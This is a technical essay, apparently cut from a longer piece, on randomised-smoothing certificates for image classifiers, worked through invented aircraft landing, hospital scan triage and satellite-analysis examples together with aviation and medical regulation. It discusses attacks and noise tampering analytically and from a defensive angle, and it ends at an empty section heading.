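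| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

A landing aid fails catastrophically if it wrongly keeps answering "clear" until it is too late to climb away. The FAA requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects one during the operating life of all aircraft of that type.

*AMJ 25.1309*, older guidance from the European regulators, gives the figure of 10⁻⁹ and explains its origin. The regulators wanted new designs to have no more than one serious accident from system failures in ten million flight hours, a rate of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. But nobody could check that target without analysing all the aircraft's systems together. The regulators therefore assumed, "arbitrarily" by their own account, that an aircraft has about 100 potential failure conditions that would prevent it from flying on and landing safely. Dividing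 10⁻⁷ equally among them gives 10⁻⁹ each. Sassofia (2024) repeats this derivation for the current European rule.

Suppose an airliner type has 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years. The fleet flies 90 million hours, so the limit allows an average of 0.09 occurrences of any one catastrophic failure condition. To show by flying, with 95% confidence, that the rate is within the limit, the manufacturer would need about three billion hours without a failure, which would take the whole fleet 1,000 years. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of individual parts and how the parts depend on each other. The FAA says such numbers should supplement engineering judgement, not replace it.

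The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. It counts any set of failures as a single failure unless someone can show that they are independent. If the designer of our landing aid installed two copies that drew their noise separately, their sampling errors would be independent. But both copies would use the same base classifier on the same runway, so if one missed a vehicle, the other probably would too. A radar would be a better second check because it detects vehicles in a different way.

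The calculation also leaves out attacks. The FAA's safety assessments allow for external events such as gusts, icing, lightning and bird strikes, but its definition of these events excludes sabotage and other intentional acts. Aviation deals with attacks through separate security standards, such as DO-326 and DO-356. There are records of how often lightning strikes aircraft, but an attacker who has found a weakness can choose the flight on which to use it. It therefore makes sense to hold the sampling error of a randomised defence to 10⁻⁹ per hour, because that error is random, but nobody can calculate a comparable figure for the attacker.

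A badly trained network doesn't fit the calculation either. The FAA distinguishes a failure, when a part stops working as intended, from an error in its requirements, design or construction. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) told Airbus, in a reply about an earlier rule proposal, that it treats design errors by converting a target such as "extremely improbable" into a required level of confidence in the development process. For catastrophic failures, the required level is Development Assurance Level A, the strictest.

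### From the hourly limit to α

Cohen and colleagues' certification procedure limits the chance of an invalid certificate to α. We can work out what α should be for the landing aid by starting with the most favourable vote, in which the classifier assigns all n noisy copies of an image to the same class.

If the true probability of that class is p, a unanimous vote has probability pⁿ. The procedure looks for the value of p at which this probability equals α:

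pⁿ = α, so p = α^(1/n).

This value is the lower bound on p_A. If the true probability were any smaller, the chance of a unanimous vote would be less than α. Putting the bound into the two-class radius formula gives

R_max = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

No image can get a larger certified radius than this with n copies, even if the base classifier gives the same answer everywhere.

The landing aid makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If it certifies every one with α at the usual 0.001, it may issue up to 36 invalid certificates an hour on average. To keep the total chance of an invalid certificate below 10⁻⁹ an hour, the designer has to divide that limit by the number of decisions:

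α = 10⁻⁹ / 36,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴.

Adding the chances this way gives an upper limit whether or not the errors are independent, so the designer doesn't have to know how errors in successive frames are related.

The stricter α is 36 billion times smaller than 0.001, but its effect on the radius depends on the number of copies:

| Noisy copies per decision | Model runs per second | Largest radius, α = 0.001 | Largest radius, α = 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
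|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 1.50σ | 0.62σ |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 2.46σ | 1.87σ |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 3.20σ | 2.74σ |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 3.81σ | 3.42σ |

The radius falls by only a tenth with 100,000 copies, but by more than half with 100. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that, with 100,000 copies, the share of ImageNet images they could certify was not very sensitive to α.

The number of copies needed for a given bound is ln α / ln p, which grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Tightening α from 0.001 to 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ therefore multiplies that number by only about 4.5. The landing aid can regain its 1.50σ bound with 452 copies, or its 3.81σ bound with about 452,000.

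An aircraft may not be able to carry the computers needed. At the speeds Cohen and colleagues measured in 2019, certifying ten ImageNet photographs a second with 100,000 copies each would take 1,100 graphics cards. At the same rate, 100 copies per photograph would take two cards, and 452 would take seven. Newer processors are faster, and the approximate methods discussed for the car reduce the load further, but those methods introduce errors that α does not cover.

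The designer could instead make up for the lost radius by adding more noise. With 100 copies, restoring the old radius from 0.62σ would take about 2.4 times as much noise, which would make the runway harder to see. On ImageNet, accuracy without an attack fell from 67% to 57% when Cohen and colleagues raised σ from 0.25 to 0.5, and to 44% at 1.0. Even at σ = 1.0, they could certify a correct answer out to a distance of 3.0 for only 12% of images.

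A stricter α also makes the aid abstain more often. With 100 copies, the prediction procedure needs 67 votes for one class when α is 0.001, but 87 when α is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Suppose fog makes the classifier mislabel a fifth of the noisy copies. The aid then abstains on fewer than one such image in 1,000 at the looser α, but on about 95% of them at the stricter one. With 100,000 copies, the class needs little more than 51% of the votes even at the stricter α.

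An attacker could exploit this by weakening the vote without changing its winner. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the winning class keeps a clear lead. If the aid uses 100 copies and needs 87 votes, it abstains about once in 2,200 decisions, or every three and a half minutes, when the winning class has a probability of 0.95. Guaranteeing that probability throughout the certified radius reduces it by σΦ⁻¹(0.95), or 1.64σ. For an image certified in the laboratory with 100,000 unanimous copies, the radius would fall from 3.42σ to 1.78σ.

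Some of the strictness comes from assuming that the aid runs all the time. The FAA normally calculates an average hourly rate by dividing the probability of failure during a flight of typical length by that length. If the aid runs only for the last three minutes of a two-hour flight, it makes 900 decisions per flight hour instead of 36,000. That allows an α 40 times larger, but raises the radius only from 0.62σ to 0.70σ with 100 copies, and from 3.42σ to 3.45σ with 100,000. The designer also has to leave part of the 10⁻⁹ for hardware faults and everything else that could cause the same failure. This lowers α, but again changes the radius only slightly, because the radius depends on the logarithm of α.

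### Why more samples do not make the answers right

An invalid certificate means that the smoothed classifier would change its answer somewhere inside the radius, but the aid may still answer correctly if nobody alters the image. A wrong decision causes an accident only if someone has left a vehicle on the runway, the aid keeps missing it as the aircraft approaches, and the pilots and air traffic controllers miss it too.

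The smoothed classifier can also make wrong decisions when every certificate is valid. If it is wrong once in 100,000 images, like the warehouse truck's classifier, it makes 0.36 wrong decisions an hour, while the limit on invalid certificates is 0.000000001 an hour. Reducing α further would make no noticeable difference to safety.

The two are easy to confuse because both seem to require more samples. Extra noisy copies of the same photograph take only computing time, but they give no information about the next runway or about how the camera behaves with ice on the lens. To show with 95% confidence that the smoothed classifier is wrong less often than once in every 36 trillion images, the rate set by α, engineers would need to test it on about 100 trillion labelled images without finding an error.

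Wrong assumptions cause a similar problem. The certificate depends on untampered random numbers, sufficiently exact arithmetic, and an attacker who stays within the radius. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that one of these assumptions is false. Reducing the total sampling error from one in a million to one in a billion then lowers the upper bound on the chance that the guarantee fails only from 0.001001 to 0.001000001. An engineer who reports only the one in a billion sampling error understates this bound by a factor of about a million.

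### What a certificate does and does not establish

Cullen and colleagues argue that people misread certificates even when the mathematics is right. A certificate measures how far an input is from the nearest one that gets a different class. Researchers often describe this as the distance to the nearest adversarial input, but that assumes the starting input was correct and had not been attacked, and nobody knows either of these things in live use.

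A valid certificate can therefore guarantee that a wrong answer caused by an attack will survive small changes to the input, as with the sticker on the stop sign. If an attacker has hidden a vehicle on the runway and the lower bound on the probability of "clear" is 99%, the picture would have to change by more than 2.33σ before the aid's output could change back to "blocked".

Cullen and colleagues use an even simpler example, a classifier that returns the same class with a probability of 75% for every input. Every input gets a certificate with a radius of 0.67σ, although the classifier has learned nothing. A landing aid that answered "clear" in this way for every runway would score perfectly if a report counted certificates without checking whether the answers were correct.

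They also point out that the size of a radius means little on its own. All the other images in a dataset might lie within a distance of 2 of a given image, or none of them might. This could be dangerous for the landing aid. From a kilometre away, a service vehicle might cover only four pixels by two. If it differs from the tarmac by half the brightness range in all three colours, it changes the image by √24 × 0.5, or 2.45. With σ at 1.0 and 100,000 copies, a picture of a clear runway could get a certified radius of 3.42. Because that radius is larger than 2.45, the certificate would guarantee that the aid still outputs "clear" when the vehicle is there.

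The same radius is too small for a change spread over the whole image. Cullen and colleagues show that the designer must then divide the Euclidean radius by the square root of the number of values in the image. For a colour camera with three million values, a radius of 3.42 allows each value to change by only about half a brightness level. A faint haze falls outside this certificate, even though a change within the certified radius could hide a vehicle.

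Certificates can even help an attacker. If the attacker sees that an image has a radius of 1.5, they can skip any smaller change. A shrinking radius also shows them that their changes are moving the image towards a different class. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend that only people with trusted access to the model should see its certificates. For example, the landing aid should not send certificates to a maintenance website. This is little protection against somebody who has bought or stolen a copy of the aid, because they can calculate the certificates themselves.

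Cullen and colleagues conclude that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable and useful information in live operation. The crew therefore has a reason to be careful when the aid cannot certify an image, but a large radius does not justify being less careful.

### Certificates as a laboratory measurement

Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is better than none, but they expect users to neglect other security measures, and they call the result security theatre. They also reject the idea that researchers can leave the problem to later product developers, because managers without technical training may already rely on the claims.

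The case for certificates is stronger in the laboratory, where engineers know the true class of every image. Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate can be the distance to the nearest adversarial input when the true class is known. They also accept that certificates may help to rank risks, although they regard this as a rule of thumb without a theoretical basis.

Suppose engineers are choosing between two networks for the landing aid and have 5,000 recorded images of runways. The first network gives a correct answer with a radius of at least 0.5 on 90% of the images, and the second does so on 70%. With α at 0.001, an average of at most five certificates per network are invalid, too few to explain the difference of 1,000 images. The engineers can also look at the 500 images on which the first network did not meet this standard. If many of them show wet runways at dusk, they know to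 collect more pictures of those conditions. At 110 seconds an image, certifying the whole set for both networks takes one graphics card about 13 days, which is practical because the test doesn't have to be run in flight.

Most of the criticism does not apply to this use of certificates, because the comparison needs neither an α of 10⁻¹⁴ nor the assumption that a live image is free from attack. The engineers still have to choose a sensible radius. If they favour the network with the largest radius, they may select the one that is worst at detecting small vehicles.

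Cullen and colleagues also want researchers to report the computing time, memory and parallel processing that each method needs, to make such comparisons easier. They cite as a model VNN-COMP, a competition that runs different methods on shared code and prescribed computers. But it covers methods that trace ranges of possible values through a network, and leaves out randomised smoothing. They doubt that results on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet carry over to other kinds of data, so an aircraft maker would need to run the comparison on its own images.

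### Rules for machine learning in aircraft

Regulators and industry are still working out how to approve such systems. A US research report from June 2026, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, describes uncertainty about how to certify them with confidence.

In Europe, EASA published a concept paper in 2024, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*. Level 1 systems assist people, and Level 2 systems team up with them. Guidance for more advanced automation is to follow. EASA describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. One of its worked examples is a visual landing guidance system, so our invented aid is close to what regulators are already considering.

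EASA lists robustness and the absence of unintended behaviour among the main challenges. In *MLEAP*, a research project for EASA on approving machine learning, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues (2024) explain that the agency uses "robustness" broadly, to cover unusual inputs, inputs unlike the training data, and adversarial inputs. They suggest separating changes to pixels from changes to objects, scenes and whole scenarios. A Euclidean certificate covers only small changes to pixels, so a tester would need another way to check how the system handles a vehicle on the runway or unfamiliar runway markings.

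The accuracy targets in *MLEAP* give an idea of how far current applications are from a catastrophic failure limit. The target was 95% accuracy for software that helps inspectors find damage on parked aircraft, and a word error rate of 10% for software that transcribes instructions from air traffic control.

EASA then published its first regulatory proposal on AI on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA says the proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and responds to the EU's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and EASA planned a second one for 2026 to adapt the general framework to each part of aviation.

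Two industry standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, are jointly writing a more technical standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Their presentation on a draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. But EUROCAE's annual report for 2025, published that month, still listed the standard as under development (EUROCAE, 2026).

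The first edition of the standard covers only models that learn from labelled examples before the aircraft enters service and do not change afterwards. It applies only up to Development Assurance Level C, the level for functions whose failure would be major. This excludes our landing aid, which needs a higher level as long as its failure could be catastrophic.

The designer could change the aircraft so that a failure of the aid is no worse than major, for instance by adding the radar and letting it command a go-around on its own. The limit for sampling error would then rise to about 10⁻⁵ an hour, and the largest radius with 100 copies would rise from 0.62σ to 0.85σ. These gains are small compared with the benefit of having a second system that can detect the vehicle.

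Airbus engineers took a similarly cautious approach in a hypothetical military example. *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* (de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, 2025) describes a network that locates another aircraft in camera images during in-flight refuelling. The engineers require that the network's failures have no more than a minor effect, and assign it Level D. Their robustness requirements cover clouds in the background and a refuelling boom that blocks the view. The paper does not address information security.

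The first edition of ED-324 also leaves out information security. The committee approved a subgroup on it in July 2025, but a month later the subgroup was still drafting its terms of reference. A developer who adds a randomised defence against attackers will therefore find little about them in the main standard for machine learning, and the FAA's failure targets exclude them too. For now, the developer would have to combine EASA's work on robustness with aviation's general security standards.

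### Whether an aircraft may use random draws

Neither the announced scope of ED-324 nor the aims of EASA's concept paper rules out a system that makes random draws in flight. EASA writes of coping with the "stochastic origin" of a model's behaviour. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the European half of the committee, describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" that other avionics software lacks. But a trained network with fixed weights normally gives the same answer every time it receives the same image, so these remarks fit the chance involved in training better than fresh noise at every decision. A developer shouldn't read them as permission to add such noise in flight.

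The committee's presentation treats a finished model as software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. It treats the supporting hardware as something that can fail at random. A randomised defence doesn't fit neatly into either group, because its software can be correct and still give different answers to the same image. On the other hand, the committee describes its approach as based on performance, with thresholds and accepted errors. A developer could use this to argue for a requirement such as the following:

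- The aid answers or abstains within 100 milliseconds.
- The probability that it returns a class other than the smoothed classifier's is at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per decision.
- It abstains on no more than a stated share of images in each kind of weather.

Such behaviour is random but bounded. To verify the second point, testers have to check the voting procedure, the source of the noise and the calculation of α, and then run enough repeated tests to catch a programming mistake. Showing an image once and comparing the answer with the expected one is not enough. They also need a separate requirement for how often the smoothed classifier itself is wrong, because the second point would hold even for an aid that always answered "clear".

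EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss flight-software company, examined the computing side in a joint project. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) describe checks on the version of a network that will run in the aircraft, including its execution time and memory use. They consider it fundamental that performance guarantees still hold when the network is moved from the development computer to the aircraft's own. The report is not binding, but the principle applies directly to smoothing. If the laboratory used 100,000 copies and the aircraft has time for only 100, the failure probability calculated in the laboratory does not apply to the aid's decisions in flight.

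Generating the noise takes computing time. For a camera with three million colour values, 100 copies at ten decisions a second require three billion random numbers a second. With a fixed number of copies, every image takes the same amount of work, which makes the slowest case easier to measure. If the aid instead keeps drawing copies until one class has a clear lead, an attacker can make it run longest by bringing the vote close to even. The designer would then need to cap the number of copies and have the aid abstain on reaching the cap, while the aircraft still has enough height to climb away.

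## A medical image classifier whose answers must be repeatable

A hospital keeps a scan and its result for years, and other people may run the scan again, so the classifier must give the same answer each time. The landing aid doesn't need this repeatability because it replaces each decision a tenth of a second later.

In an invented hospital, a classifier sorts head scans into "urgent" and "routine". A radiologist reads urgent scans at once, while routine ones wait up to six hours. The classifier takes a majority vote over 100 noisy copies and draws fresh noise on every run, so two runs on the same file can give different answers:

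| Noisy copies labelled urgent | Chance that one run flags the scan | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 62% | 47% |
| 55% | 82% | 30% |
| 60% | 97% | 5% |
| 70% | Almost 100% | Less than 0.01% |

The hospital could instead use Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure, which, with α set to 0.001, gives an answer only if at least 67 votes agree. Two runs then almost never give opposite answers, but one may answer while the other abstains. If the classifier labels 67% of a scan's copies urgent, about 54% of runs flag the scan and the rest abstain.

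Using more copies reduces the number of scans affected. With 100 copies, two runs disagree at least 5% of the time if between 57% and 75% of the copies are classified as urgent. With 10,000 copies, the number that *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses in its experiments, that range narrows to about 50.7–52.6%.

A doctor who doubts an answer may run the classifier again as a second opinion. But the second run uses the same network and the same picture, so it only adds another random draw. If doctors rerun every "routine" answer once, the chance of a flag rises from 62% to 86% for one scan, and the chance of a false alarm rises from 18% to 33% for a healthy one.

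Auditors have a similar problem. Suppose they rerun 10,000 stored scans, and 2% of these are so close to the decision boundary that two runs disagree 30% of the time. About 60 answers will differ from the hospital's records, and the auditors can't tell from the answers alone whether someone has changed the software or the files. If an investigator reruns a scan after a missed bleed and gets "urgent", they don't know why the patient's doctor saw "routine".

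In a clinical trial of the device, the protocol has to specify in advance which run of the classifier counts for each scan. Otherwise staff could rerun the classifier on scans with disappointing answers, and the trial would overstate how well the device works for patients.

### Ordinary variation between images

A deterministic classifier can also give different answers for two pictures of the same patient. *Improving the repeatability of deep learning models with Monte Carlo dropout* (Lemay, Hoebel and colleagues, 2022) shows two photographs of one precancerous cervix from the same visit. The model scored the first at 0.01 (almost certainly normal) and the second at 0.98 (almost certainly precancerous). Nobody had attacked either photograph, and the model made no random draws.

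Lemay and colleagues then tested whether chance could make answers more stable. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this at the time of use and averages the results of many runs. The table shows how often two-class models gave different answers for images of the same patient:

| Task | Ordinary model | With Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|
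| Knee osteoarthritis | 5% | 2% |
| Cervical screening | 23% | 13% |
| Breast density | 22% | 19% |
| Retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease | 31% | 25% |

The knee figures are less informative because the second image was an altered copy of the first, for instance a mirror image. Training with dropout improved repeatability even without random draws at the time of use, so the draws account for only part of the improvement. Using more than about 20 runs gave little further benefit. For one model that scored the eye disease on a continuous scale, disagreement rose from 16% to 47%.

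Averaging over random draws can therefore make a classifier more consistent between two pictures, while making its answer for a single picture less predictable. Some medical researchers already accept this trade-off. For example, *Leveraging deep learning to infer continuous predictions from ordinal labels* averages 50 randomised runs, partly to estimate the model's uncertainty.

### Who gains from an altered scan

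The motive for a deliberate attack in medicine is often money. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018) explains that insurers often demand a specific test as proof of a diagnosis before they pay a claim. If software reads that test, a dishonest clinic could alter the image slightly to get paid for treatment that the patient doesn't need. The paper compares this to upcoding, in which providers look for combinations of billing codes that pay more. It also predicts that drug trials will rely increasingly on algorithms to measure whether a treatment works, which would give a drug's maker a reason to influence the readings.

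*An Attack Method for Medical Insurance Claim Fraud Detection* (Pang and Li, 2025) describes using a generative adversarial network (a pair of neural networks trained against each other) to subtly alter real insurance records. The aim was to get fraudulent claims past detection software. This supports the claim of a financial motive, but it is weak evidence of how easily someone could attack a scan.

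*SafeMed-R1* (2025) describes an image-based test for a model that answers written questions about medical images. The attacker changes the image with FGSM, PGD or the Carlini–Wagner attack and leaves the question unchanged. The attack succeeds if the model's final answer differs from its answer to the original image.

That definition needs adjusting for a randomised classifier, whose answer can change between runs on the same unaltered scan. If two such runs disagree 5% of the time, a harmless change to the scan will appear to be a successful attack 5% of the time. Testers should measure this background rate first and compare the attack's success rate with it.

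A clinic that owns the scanner can alter a file before anyone else sees it. It can also resubmit a rejected file, so an insurer that uses fresh noise for each submission should store its answers and return the same one when it receives an identical file, as the plant's filter could.

An extreme change in score does not prove that someone attacked the image, as the two cervix photographs show. An investigator can rerun the same file to measure the effect of the random draws, then run another picture from the same visit to see the effect of lighting and position. Comparing the file with the scanner's original copy would show whether anyone had changed it, provided an attacker could not also alter the original.

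### How smoothing can erase a disease

Noise reduces accuracy more for some diseases than for others. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, trace the difference to the shape of each class's decision region, which is the set of images that the base classifier assigns to that class. Suppose the scans with a rare kind of bleed form a small pocket surrounded by "routine" scans. Noise moves each copy of a scan in a random direction, and a large enough move in any direction takes the copy out of the pocket. The majority vote may then be "routine" even though the base classifier labels the original scan "urgent".

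The size of the image matters too. If an image has d pixel values and the noise has standard deviation σ, the noise moves a copy by a distance close to σ√d. If the pocket is a ball of radius R, most copies of even its central image land outside once

σ > R/√d.

Mohapatra and colleagues prove a more cautious limit. With c classes, the pocket has vanished from the smoothed classifier if σ is greater than R√c/√d. For two classes, 50 dimensions and a radius of 1, this limit is 0.2. They calculated the exact value as 0.141, which agrees with the simpler formula.

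When pixel values run from 0 to 1, all images fit in a ball of radius √d/2. With this radius, the limit for two classes is σ = 0.707, whatever the size of the image. With more noise than that, the smoothed classifier can't certify any image of a class whose region lies inside the ball. Cohen and colleagues tested noise levels up to 1.0.

A narrow region that is open on one side also shrinks, by an amount proportional to σ, but never disappears. With two classes, such as "urgent" and "routine", this applies to every region that fits inside a cone, however wide the cone.

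Mohapatra and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10, using classifiers trained with the same level of noise that they used for smoothing. The average radius for all images counts a wrong answer as zero:

| σ | Accuracy, worst class | Accuracy, best class | Average radius, all images | Average radius, correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.42 | 0.56 |
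| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 0.32 | 1.80 |

A developer who looked only at the last column would choose the highest noise level, where the classifier gets almost nothing right in its worst class. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) calls the gap between classes a serious fairness issue that must be solved before smoothing is fully usable in practice.

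Smoothing reduces accuracy more when it is added to a finished classifier without retraining. On ImageNet, accuracy for the median class fell from 78% without noise to 10% at σ = 0.25. At σ = 0.5, accuracy was zero for at least three-quarters of the classes. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that a classifier it has already bought will stay accurate once smoothing is added.

Training with more noisy copies of each image does not reliably fix the problem. At σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, using ten copies instead of one raised accuracy in the worst class from 55% to 68%, but using 50 lowered it to 48%. At σ = 0.5, using 50 copies reduced it to zero.

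Researchers have begun to apply smoothing to medical images. *SafeMed-R1* uses it to certify answers about them, and *CalCErt* (2026) cites earlier work on certifying software that outlines organs or lesions. *CalCErt* itself certifies calibration. A calibrated model that reports 90% confidence is right about 90% of the time. A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no results broken down by disease for smoothed medical classifiers. The CIFAR-10 figures are therefore a reason to test a smoothed classifier on each disease, but they can't predict how much accuracy our hospital's classifier would lose.

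Overall accuracy can barely change even when smoothing makes a classifier much worse at recognising a rare disease. If a disease appears in 2% of scans and smoothing reduces the classifier's accuracy on those scans from 90% to 50%, that drop lowers overall accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points.

### When the classifier abstains

For the same reason, the classifier can abstain more often on urgent scans than on routine ones. Noise splits the vote on scans near the edge of a small region. Suppose our hospital processes 1,000 scans a day, of which 20 show a bleed that needs treatment within an hour. The classifier abstains on four of the 20, labels one "routine" and flags the other 15. It also abstains on 49 of the 980 other scans. These figures are all invented.

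If abstentions go to the front of the queue, a radiologist reads 19 of the 20 bleeds in time. At five minutes a scan, the 53 abstentions add about 4.4 hours of priority reading a day. If abstentions join the ordinary queue, they add no priority reading, but five patients with bleeds may wait six hours. If nobody reads them because staff take the absence of a flag to mean "routine", the hospital may miss those five bleeds altogether.

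The manufacturer could report that the classifier found 15 of the 16 bleeds on which it gave an answer, or 94%. The relevant figure for patients is 15 of all 20 bleeds, or 75%, plus any the radiologists find among the abstentions.

Referring a scan to a clinician is a safe fallback only if the clinician can read it before the delay harms the patient. Waiting until the next morning may do no harm for a slow-growing lesion but could be fatal for a bleed. A small hospital with no radiologist at night therefore needs another arrangement, such as a remote reading service.

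The fallback must also cope with a sudden rise in abstentions. At the normal rate, our hospital has about two an hour, which together take 11 minutes to read. If a new scanner or an attack raises the rate to 30% of scans, each hour's abstentions take 62 minutes to read. A single radiologist then falls further behind every hour, even without opening any of the scans the classifier has flagged.

Staff may be tempted to rerun the classifier on a scan until it answers. This clears the queue, but these are the scans on which the classifier is least reliable. If the hospital wants a second attempt, the manufacturer should build it into the procedure and include it in the tests.

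### What medical regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that manufacturers evaluate repeatability when feasible and appropriate, with details that depend on the device. It also recommends reporting results separately by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease, hospital and scanner type, because good performance in some groups may hide poor performance in others. The guidance covers cybersecurity and monitoring after sale as well.

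In its draft guidance, the FDA asks how the manufacturer will record the "version or state" of the device used for each patient in a clinical study. For a randomised classifier, it would be sensible to include the random numbers in that state. The guidance is not binding. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* on 2 October 2026 that the FDA had yet to finalise it and had made doing so a priority for the coming year.

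The FDA's final guidance on changes after approval is dated 18 August 2025 (Yoo, 2025, *FDA final guidance on PCCP*). Under a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes planned changes and how it will test them, and can then make them without a new application each time. Changing the noise level or the number of copies can alter accuracy for some diseases as much as retraining does, so such a plan should treat these settings as part of the model.

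The FDA also published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices in August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA paper discusses the difficulty of monitoring non-deterministic systems. The FDA paper sets no requirements, and an ordinary classifier with added noise is not generative AI.

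The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) explains how the medical-device regulations and the AI Act apply together. Al-Faruque (2025), in *MDCG guidance clarifies requirements for AI products*, reports that the guidance covers risk, conformity assessment and changes planned in advance. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, manufacturers of high-risk devices must also look for and reduce harmful bias, and the devices must log events automatically throughout their lives.

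*Using artificial intelligence in medical devices*, from the Finnish medicines agency Fimea, adds that high-risk devices need technical solutions to weaknesses specific to AI. Manufacturers must also respond to security incidents and prevent anyone from manipulating the model. According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*, the AI Act's high-risk rules will apply from 2 August 2028 to medical devices that need an outside conformity assessment. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing device law gives equal protection.

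### Tests for the hospital's classifier

Testers could measure repeat-run agreement by classifying 10,000 noisy copies of each test scan once, then using the share of urgent votes to calculate how often a 100-copy vote would change. This takes less computing than running every scan hundreds of times. Testers should still rerun some scans in full to catch mistakes in how the software draws its noise. A separate test with two pictures from the same visit would measure ordinary variation.

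Testers should run the same scans with and without smoothing, at the noise level and number of copies that the hospital will use, and report the results by disease and patient group. They should count abstentions separately from wrong answers. Estimates for small groups will be imprecise. If the classifier finds 27 of 30 cases of a rare bleed, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 73% to 98%, so the manufacturer may have to collect more cases before it can rule out a serious drop in detection.

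The logs must allow someone to replay a decision exactly. Storing the noise for 100 copies of a 512-by-512 scan would take about 105 megabytes, but the software can store the random seed in a few bytes and regenerate the noise from it. It must also record the original image, the versions of the model and other software, the type of processor, the settings, the vote count and the answer that the doctor saw. Every month, testers can replay a sample of old decisions to check that all the results match the logs.

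After a missed bleed, the investigator should replay the original decision and rerun the classifier on the scan 1,000 times with fresh noise. If the replay returns "routine" but 97% of the fresh runs return "urgent", the miss came from an unlucky noise draw, and using more copies would make such misses less likely. If nearly all the fresh runs return "routine", the smoothed classifier itself misses this kind of bleed, and the manufacturer has to change the model or the noise level.

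## A satellite image analyst with tampered random numbers

An investigator can use the hospital's logs to regenerate the noise behind an old decision, but not to confirm that the noise had the right distribution. If someone has tampered with the generator, the replay reproduces the tampered noise and still matches the log.

Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, use a hypothetical scenario to illustrate this kind of tampering. An analyst searches satellite images for enemy tanks that a missile system will target. Camouflage paint might fool the classifier, so the analyst uses randomised smoothing and treats the certified radius as a measure of how far to trust each detection. The attacker controls only the source of random numbers, but can use it to inflate the radius so that a false detection looks reliable, or shrink it so that the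 analyst doubts or overlooks a real tank.

Tampering with the random numbers removes the guarantee that small changes to the image won't change the answer. Even without tampering, a large radius doesn't show that the answer is right, as with the sticker on the stop sign.

### From random bits to Gaussian noise

Software usually makes noise in two stages. A pseudorandom number generator first expands a starting value, the seed, into a long stream of bits that look random but depend only on the seed. Dahiya and colleagues used PCG64, the default generator in the widely used Python library NumPy. It produces 64 bits at a time, and each bit should be 0 or 1 with equal probability.

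A second program turns these uniform bits into Gaussian noise. NumPy uses the ziggurat method, which covers the bell curve with 256 strips of equal area. Of each 64 bits, eight choose a strip, one sets the noise value's sign, and most of the rest place the value within the strip. Because the strips have equal areas, choosing each with equal probability reproduces the bell curve, after a small correction at their edges.

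An attacker can exploit the conversion of random bits into noise because some bits affect the noise much more than others. If the sign bit is always 0, the noise covers only half of its bell curve, even though the other 63 bits are still perfectly random.

Dahiya and colleagues tampered with each group of bits in turn. One attack makes some negative values positive, which skews the noise. Another halves the strip number for some values, which pulls them towards zero. A third alters the 55 remaining bits so that fewer values fall near zero.

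### How misshapen noise changes the radius

The radius formula uses σ and the winning class's share of the vote, and it is valid only if the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If the noise is weaker, the noisy copies look more like the original and more of them get the same class, so the calculated radius grows although the classifier hasn't changed.

In an invented example, the classifier labels 60% of properly noisy copies "tank", which gives a radius of 0.25σ. With noise pulled towards zero, it labels 90% of them "tank", and the formula gives 1.28σ, about five times as much. Noise that is too strong shrinks the radius or makes the software abstain.

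Skewed noise also changes which picture the software certifies. If every noise value is positive, each copy is brighter than the original by 0.8σ on average, and the values have a standard deviation of only 0.6σ around that average. The software is then certifying a brighter picture with weaker noise. With σ at 0.25, as in the experiment below, the brighter version of a CIFAR-10 photograph lies at a Euclidean distance of 11 from the original. Even if the attacker flips only every fifth negative value, the distance is 2.2. Both distances exceed 0.80, the largest radius that the experiment could certify, so neither certificate covers the original photograph.

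### What the tampering achieved

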